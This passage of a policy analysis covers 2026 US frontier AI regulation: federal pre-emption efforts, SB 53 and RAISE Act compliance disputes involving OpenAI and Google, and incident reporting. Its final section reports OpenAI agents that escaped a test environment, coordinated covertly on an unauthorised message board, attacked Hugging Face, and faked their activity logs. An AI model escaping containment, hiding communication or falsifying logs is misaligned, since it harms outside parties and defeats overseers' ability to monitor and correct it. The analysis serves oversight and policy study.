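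On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the US attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the funds in a federal broadband programme that are not used to build networks. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

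An executive order is the president's instruction to federal officials and cannot repeal or suspend a state statute. Under the US Constitution, the federal law that overrides conflicting state law consists of the Constitution itself, treaties, statutes passed by Congress, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. The president can order government lawyers to sue a state, ask agencies to use their existing powers, and withhold grants where Congress has left the executive branch that choice. A state can contest each of these actions in court.

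If Larch stopped following the RAISE Act in January 2027 and cited the order, New York's attorney general could still sue it, because the order itself gives Larch no defence. Larch would have to win on other grounds. It could argue that the act violates the First Amendment or unduly burdens trade between states, and the Justice Department might support it, as it supported xAI in Colorado.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that campaigns against pre-emption, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The administration's conduct is consistent with his view. It sued over Colorado's law, and on 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration would have needed neither step if the order had already displaced state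 laws.

An executive order can still discourage states from legislating. A lawsuit is expensive to defend, and a legislator may not want to risk broadband money for a disputed bill. Colorado replaced its AI Act a few weeks after the federal government joined xAI's suit. The suit probably added to the pressure to replace the act, although the state had already been reconsidering it.

### Agencies and courts in 2026

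On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that relies on a different argument. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Pre-emption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and implied when a state law conflicts with a federal law that does not mention pre-emption.

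A policy statement explains to companies how an agency understands the law. It is not a regulation, and a court can reject its reasoning. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to pre-empt state law. The commission's theory also requires the state law to conflict with an existing federal rule, but Congress had passed no general AI safety law that a safety plan could contradict.

By 29 November 2026 neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling on the question, according to Broadband Breakfast.

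### Two bills in Congress

Unlike the president, Congress can override state laws. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In return, it would have given large developers federal duties that LawAI describes as similar to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and added outside audits. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

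In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those subjects cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

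Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. That argument weakened when New York copied California's definitions and plan requirements, because a developer can now comply with most of both laws using one set of documents. It became somewhat stronger again when Illinois passed a law that also requires an audit.

A better argument for the bill is that it could set minimum requirements for safety plans, which neither state does. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set them (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Larch could then no longer decide alone what its plan had to contain. But if the Under Secretary set weak requirements, states could not make up for it, as happened with cigarette warnings.

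A coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and Encode, therefore wrote to the Senate on 16 September to ask for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal "strong floor" that preserves states' right to add to it. They argued that companies' voluntary agreements "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

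### The voluntary federal commitments

The White House had been negotiating such agreements since the summer. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that increased federal attention to the most powerful models, and by July officials were discussing voluntary release standards with the companies (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). In August the administration finalised a testing framework that asks companies to let the government preview powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports, so outsiders could not tell what the companies had been asked to do.

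On 30 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a public document. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), to give the staff who oversee models enough authority, and to use outside evaluators. An independent committee of each company's board would review reports on the company's controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

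On paper, the commitment goes further than California or New York law in one way, because neither state requires developers to use outside evaluators. But ignoring the commitment is not illegal, whereas a developer that ignores its own safety plan violates SB 53 and, from January, the RAISE Act. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the commitment a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions about governing frontier models unanswered.

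State law may give the commitment some legal weight, because both states prohibit misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company publicly claimed to be honouring the commitment when it was not, a state attorney general might be able to sue. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

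The commitment does not pre-empt anything. It is an agreement between companies and the White House, and the states did not sign it.

### Congress after the 2026 elections

Duball wrote in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. The November elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers, with 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, by WilmerHale's count. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats will therefore need some Republican support to pass any AI law, and much more if Trump vetoes it.

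On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act, which now calls for "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposed SB 53, is still arguing for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

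Under a federal floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose Congress required an annual audit and gave developers 15 days to report an incident. New York requires no audit but allows only 72 hours. New York's deadline would survive if a court compared the laws clause by clause. But a court that compared them as a whole might decide that the federal law was more protective and displace the entire RAISE Act, including the shorter deadline. The bill's drafters could prevent this by stating that each state requirement must be judged separately.

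They are unlikely to settle the matter before New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

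## What developers published, and disputes over whether they complied

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so companies' conduct over the following eleven months is the first evidence of how a self-reporting law works for frontier models. The law requires large developers to follow their own safety plans. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI twice that year of breaking its plan. OpenAI replied both times that it was complying with the law.

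### Two plans per company

SB 53 has no equivalent of New York's public list of large frontier developers. Brookings estimated that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to METR, these five named companies and seven others, including Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, had published safety plans by December 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since each written a safety plan for regulators and kept their original, voluntary one. Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's law. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Anthropic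 wrote that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI published its plan for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 and still uses its original Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the plan it published to comply with the law. If a company makes its strictest promises only in a separate voluntary policy, it can drop them without facing that penalty, as long as it doesn't mislead the public about them.

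### What happens when a model becomes dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for a model's hacking ability. A model is "High" if, for instance, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must then add safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

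OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, sorts models into three tiers. Its definition of Tier 3 for hacking is almost identical to the definition of Critical in OpenAI's voluntary policy. The voluntary policy would require OpenAI to halt development of a model that reached this level, but the framework contains no such promise. In the framework, OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", unless further safeguards reduce that risk. A model within those levels "may be approved for continued development and internal use", which implies that OpenAI could stop work on a riskier model but doesn't commit it to doing so. The framework gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk, so OpenAI would have to judge whether a model exceeds it.

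Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes thresholds in the company's voluntary policy that "map to required security and deployment mitigations". Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's findings, describes the plan Anthropic wrote for SB 53 as much thinner, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk tiers.

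In February 2026 Anthropic also weakened the voluntary policy. Version 3.0 dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His account still shows that under any plan of this kind, the more a company stands to lose if a model crosses a threshold, the more reason its staff have to conclude that the model is below it. Under SB 53, the same company runs the test.

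The new version also added regular risk reports, reviews by outside experts and a public roadmap for safety work, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports, External Review*. These give outsiders more to examine, although Anthropic has promised less about what it will do if they find a problem. When Anthropic announced its SB 53 plan, it wrote that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months after that announcement, it openly dropped a commitment from the policy that it had kept outside the law.

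xAI's plan of August 2025 contained a promise that outsiders could check more easily. It set a limit on MASK, a test of how often a model lies, and xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Anyone could see that 71.9 is more than 50, so the dispute moved from the result to which models the rule covered. SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI broke no California duty, but a company could make the same argument about a plan that the law now requires it to follow.

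In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that several safety experts thought the models had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed that they had on a plain reading of the definition. But he pointed out that the definition requires flaws "of all severity levels", and that outsiders could not tell whether the flaws used in the attack met this requirement. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models were Critical.

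On 7 August OpenAI determined that a different model in development, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models and an indefinite hold on its largest planned training run of that type. The company also stopped many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. Some Astra training continued under the new controls, and OpenAI released the model in early September.

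This slowdown had downsides for OpenAI, so it is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on its own warning signs. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development." The promise applied only until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and the 2025 plan did not define that standard. Outsiders can read about the safeguards that OpenAI introduced in August but have no earlier specification to compare them with.

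### How researchers graded the plans

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, graded twelve companies' plans in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, how it decides what is acceptable, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. The researchers gave each company a percentage score on each criterion and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

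Anthropic received the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scores are low partly because a young industry is being compared with much older ones. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors.

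Nearly all the plans shared several weaknesses. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed yet, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. For loss of control, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

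The plans' noncommittal wording is the weakness that matters most for SB 53. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". A company that promises only to consider a pause keeps its promise even if it decides against one. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the plans were more useful to companies for improving their own work than to outsiders for holding the companies to account.

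The scores measure what a company wrote, which may differ from what its staff do, and they reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. Larch, the imaginary developer with the biology test, could score well with a detailed plan that its engineers ignore. Grading also involves judgement, although anyone who disagrees with a score can read the reasons for it.

These grades apply to plans that companies wrote before SB 53 took effect. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had judged one of them even more harshly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. OpenAI's newer plan, the Frontier Governance Framework, has some of the same faults. It says the company "may solicit" advice from outside experts, so OpenAI could consult none and still be following the plan. The company estimates risks using its tiers "where appropriate and practicable",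 and the plan calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

### Reports on internal use

Outsiders know even less about models that a company uses only internally. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide to the internal-use summaries that California and New York require. They note that both laws leave developers "significant discretion" over what to include.

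To comply with SB 53, Larch might write a page stating that its staff had assessed its newest internal model and found the risk acceptable. Under the guide, Larch would have to explain why it believed the risk was acceptable. It would report separately on the danger that a model misbehaves on its own initiative and the danger that an employee or contractor misuses or steals a model. For each, it would provide evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

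Evidence of a misbehaving model's means would include its scores on difficult tests and how much of Larch's own research it carries out. As evidence of motive, Larch would report any misbehaviour its staff had seen and the results of "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to break the rules. For opportunity, Larch would list the systems the model can reach and explain how staff monitor it. The report on employees would include how many people have each level of access and how Larch vets them. Larch would send that part to regulators confidentially, because the details could help someone plan a theft.

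Delaney and colleagues also want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. SB 53's default schedule of one report every three months can be too slow. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it publicly on 7 April. A developer on a three-month schedule could send one summary in mid-February and the next in mid-May, so neither would arrive during those six weeks.

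Many of the guide's recommendations are based on risk reports that companies such as Anthropic already publish, which shows that much of this reporting is feasible. But the guide is voluntary, and because the summaries sent to Cal OES are confidential, the public cannot tell whether any company gives the state this much detail.

### The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking ability. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. It wrote in the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

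The Midas Project argued that one of those safeguards was missing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" if the company widely uses a model with High hacking ability internally. A misaligned model might deceive its developer or sabotage research, and one that is also good at hacking could be harder to contain.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the plan. The company had written in its full safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said GPT-5.3-Codex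 had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was "confident" it was complying with SB 53.

The plan gives OpenAI's reading some support, because the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in its description of the danger that such a model could pose. But the list of required safeguards beside that description does not mention autonomy. The list does include other conditions, such as requiring some safeguards only for external deployment, so OpenAI could easily have added this one. Another table in the plan already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High capability in any area. If OpenAI's reading is right, the rule for hacking largely repeats that requirement.

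Zach Stein-Perlman, who was outside the company, had also interpreted the rule before the dispute. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that High hacking ability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. The Midas Project's reading is therefore the more natural one, though his "probably" suggests that the text was not perfectly clear.

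Nathan Calvin of Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. He objected that OpenAI could have updated its plan before releasing the model, which SB 53 would have allowed. Instead, OpenAI used the safety report for that model, which the rule would have affected, to explain what it had meant. If a company can do this whenever its wording becomes inconvenient, the duty to follow a plan becomes much weaker.

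OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but the system reviewed their activity only afterwards. In its own report, OpenAI acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's monitoring did not meet it.

The public evidence on whether the model had long-range autonomy is mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The model completed 80% of the scenarios in simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with about 53% for its predecessor. The company wrote that these results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours on difficult hacking tasks. But when Irregular,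 an outside security firm, gave the model attacks that required planning over many stages, it solved none.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked the necessary autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks on its own. That is a fair reason for caution, but such rankings mostly measure ordinary work, while the plan defines long-range autonomy as enough to carry out a serious threat such as a cyberattack.

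Other questions depend on records that only OpenAI has. The requirement covers "large-scale" internal use, and the company did not publish how many of its staff used the model or for what. Drafts and messages from 2025 could show whether the plan's writers had autonomy in mind, and messages from the weeks before the release could show whether anyone had warned that a safeguard was missing. SB 53 excuses some false statements made in good faith, so these records could matter even if a court rejected OpenAI's reading of its plan.

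A court would also have to decide how to interpret a safety plan. Stelling and colleagues noted that it was unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own plan under SB 53. The act does not specify whether a court should follow the ordinary meaning of the plan's words or what the company says it intended. A ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex could have settled this question for every developer.

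The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

After the July attack, Johnston raised the complaint again, telling Nolan that the models involved clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Those models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Even on OpenAI's reading, they needed misalignment safeguards if the company was using them widely. The attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

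### A similar dispute with Google

In the same month, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety plan calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

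Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google published a separate report for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this model from the start.

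If so, people used a new frontier model for seven days while Google referred them to tests of its predecessor. The timing and the jump in scores make this plausible but do not prove it, because a company can also raise a model's score by giving it more time to reason. Google's engineers know which model was running, but users saw only the product name, which had not changed.

### The September complaint about missing risk tiers

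The Midas Project's second complaint against OpenAI concerned the plan the company had published in May. In an analysis reported on 14 September 2026, the group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year. It objected that OpenAI had not published required risk assessments, particularly for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

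OpenAI's plan has four categories of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Every category except harmful manipulation has three risk tiers. OpenAI wrote that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It also wrote that it would "publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" when it launched a model.

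OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that their system cards mentioned no tiers and had no sections for the four categories. OpenAI instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework and classified Astra as Critical for hacking.

OpenAI again told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety plans. It said the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and that it used the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit "specific regulatory requirements".

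This is a reasonable answer for hacking. The definitions of Critical and Tier 3 are nearly identical, so anyone who compares the two plans can work out that Astra belongs in Tier 3. The top two biological tiers also closely match the older plan's High and Critical thresholds. Readers therefore lose very little information when the tier numbers for hacking and biology are left out.

The answer is much weaker for loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess this risk as a whole. The framework does cover one part of the risk, a model's ability to speed up AI research. But the loss-of-control tiers in the newer plan also depend on whether a model can evade its developer's monitoring. A model reaches Tier 2 if it works at roughly the level of a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, and Tier 3 if monitoring can no longer rule out that it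 is escaping human control. A reader cannot work out Astra's loss-of-control tier from its hacking rating. A system card might include some relevant tests, such as whether a model deceives its users, without stating what the results imply about control.

OpenAI could argue that it never promised to publish a tier. It promised "details" of its assessments, said it would use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and warned that most of the loss-of-control tiers might change substantially. On that reading, a system card with some relevant test results could be enough.

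But the transparency report that SB 53 requires must also summarise OpenAI's assessments of catastrophic risk, which includes a model escaping its developer's control. OpenAI wrote in its plan that it "currently" estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. If it made this estimate for Astra, it should have published a summary, and if it made no estimate, it appears to have departed from its plan. The September complaint is stronger than the February one because it depends less on what OpenAI meant and more on whether a document exists.

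The public can check the system cards for a loss-of-control assessment, but not whether OpenAI carried one out and kept it private. The seriousness of the omission depends largely on whether it did. If its safety staff assigned Astra a tier and considered that tier before the release, the company failed to publish its assessment. If nobody assigned a tier, OpenAI released a model with Critical hacking ability without completing a review that its own plan describes. The attorney general could find out by suing and obtaining the records of the decision.

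SB 53 does not require the attorney general to answer a complaint or disclose an investigation, so the Midas Project may never learn what happened to either complaint. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026), but that suit centres on the July attack on Hugging Face.

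## The 2026 Hugging Face attack and the limits of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a long task on its own, for instance by writing and running programs. The attack was the first public test of SB 53's requirement that developers report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, and California officials said it fell below the reporting threshold. In November, the attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

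### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. It intended the agents to work without internet access and, in most cases, without contacting one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, describes how the agents, without being told to, found ways to communicate, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

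OpenAI saw the first signs weeks before the attack, in late May, when a team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw that agents had reached the internet. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security investigation and cut off some of the agents' access. It wrote that the people leading this response did not recognise that the agents had been communicating, or what that meant. OpenAI then resumed the tests.

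According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents began breaking into Hugging Face around 10 July. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the November lawsuit. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, and some copied private test material into a public dataset.

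Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company went to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

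Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. The company says its own security alert on 19 July led it to agents that were by then attacking its internal network, and that it connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day. It announced its involvement on 21 July. But according to the attorney general, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack days before OpenAI did.

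The immediate damage was limited, and no public account mentions an injury. OpenAI still called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first statement and a "warning shot" in August.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation on 26 August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators also found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

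OpenAI voluntarily gave these investigators access and set the limits of their work. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. Their report therefore covers the agents' behaviour much better than it covers what OpenAI's managers knew and when.

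### SB 53's four kinds of incident

OpenAI had to report the attack only if it fit one of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four clearly did not apply, because they require actual harm of a kind the attack did not cause.

Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Even if the agents reached any weights, that alone would therefore not make the attack reportable.

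Harm from a catastrophic risk is also reportable. The agents' conduct matches part of the statute's definition of that risk, which includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The text in AGORA includes intangible property, so a very large theft of data or software might qualify. The known theft from Hugging Face was far smaller.

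Loss of control is the plainest description of the attack, but SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The remaining category, deception by a model, does not require an injury. But the deception must subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

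In July it was hard to tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might just have used every available means of solving the task, and that public reporting did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs are much better evidence of deception. Their purpose still matters, because altering a record clearly subverts monitoring if an agent does it to escape the notice of OpenAI's staff, but less clearly if it does it to get a higher score.

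The exclusion for evaluations probably does not exempt OpenAI from reporting. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar view, noting that an attack on a real company did not appear to be part of the test plan.

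The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that the attack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, so it was far less severe than a disaster that kills 50 people. Arguably, almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little. But in this attack, hundreds of agents worked together for days against real companies without human direction. OpenAI itself called this evidence that such agents can now "work around technical controls", and it locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible.

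The size of the increase in risk depends on the baseline, which SB 53 does not specify. The attack demonstrated a large increase compared with what OpenAI believed in June about its ability to contain the model, but the increase may have been small compared with the risk from other models that were already good at hacking.

The case for calling the attack reportable is therefore stronger than it was in July, but still uncertain. The deadline would also depend on why the attack qualifies. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a 15-day period starting then would have ended on 4 August. If the faked logs made the attack reportable, OpenAI could argue that the period began only when it discovered them.

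Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. New York's RAISE Act does too, so its shorter deadline would not have helped.

A report would also have given the state very little information, because SB 53 requires only a short statement of basic facts. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the attack went unnoticed, whether similar incidents had happened before, and whether any harm was continuing. By the end of August, OpenAI had voluntarily published far more than the law could have required. If OpenAI had wanted to reveal as little as possible, it could have complied fully with SB 53 and still left most of those questions unanswered.

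### The state's position and its critics

Jonathan Snow, who helps run the homeland security division of Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to capture every security incident at an AI company. Snow and his office did not say in these statements which condition the attack failed to meet. Snow spoke sixteen days before METR and Redwood Research published their finding about the logs, so his statement does not establish whether that finding would make the attack reportable.

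A narrow definition makes sense because technology companies deal with security problems constantly, and most provide no information about catastrophic risk. A California Legislature analysis of the bill described the aim as tracking "severe or high-risk events", and Newsom's expert group had also recommended starting with a short list.

A broad reporting rule could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If Larch, the imaginary developer with the biology test, had to file a detailed report each time an agent tried to leave its test environment, it could reduce its paperwork by running fewer difficult tests or monitoring them less closely. Arnold and Llerena recognise this danger and suggest setting minimum requirements for risk assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

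These reasons apply poorly to the Hugging Face attack. It was rare and harmed an outside company, and OpenAI treated it as a warning about its most capable models. A short notice to the state would have taken OpenAI almost no work compared with its own investigation. Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that SB 53 requires a developer to report only after it concludes that an incident reveals deception or a greater risk. Officials need reports earlier, to work out whether it does.

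They would require developers to report theft of a model and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with other events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures. A developer could send a brief notice first and a fuller report after dealing with the emergency. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the list of reportable events and to investigate, because officials cannot know in advance which details of a new kind of incident will matter.

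Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, became more critical over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still considered the law strong and had worked hard with Governor Newsom on a meaningful bill the governor would sign. By September, when he was running for Congress, he was calling the veto of SB 1047 a mistake. He told Mission Local that he believed the earlier bill would have covered the attack, and that people who had dismissed its risks as science fiction had been wrong.

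Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have covered more. Its reporting rule applied to incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. But OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not demonstrably increase that risk, a dispute much like the one under SB 53. SB 1047 also allowed developers to use dangerous models for evaluation, so it would not have banned the test. Its annual audit might have revealed weak controls, but only if the auditor had visited before July and examined the right systems.

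Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Bauer-Kahan, whose Assembly committee handled the law, told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the reporting thresholds when the legislature passed SB 53. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

Other incidents support her concern. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had entered outside organisations' systems without permission. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these events. KQED had observed in July that other developers' silence did not prove they had no similar incidents.

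The EU's AI Act had a different reporting threshold. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) writes that the attack was reportable under the Act and that OpenAI disclosed it to the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. A law can therefore cover this kind of event, although Herbosch warns that future incidents may fall outside the European rule too.

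### OpenAI's proposed amendments

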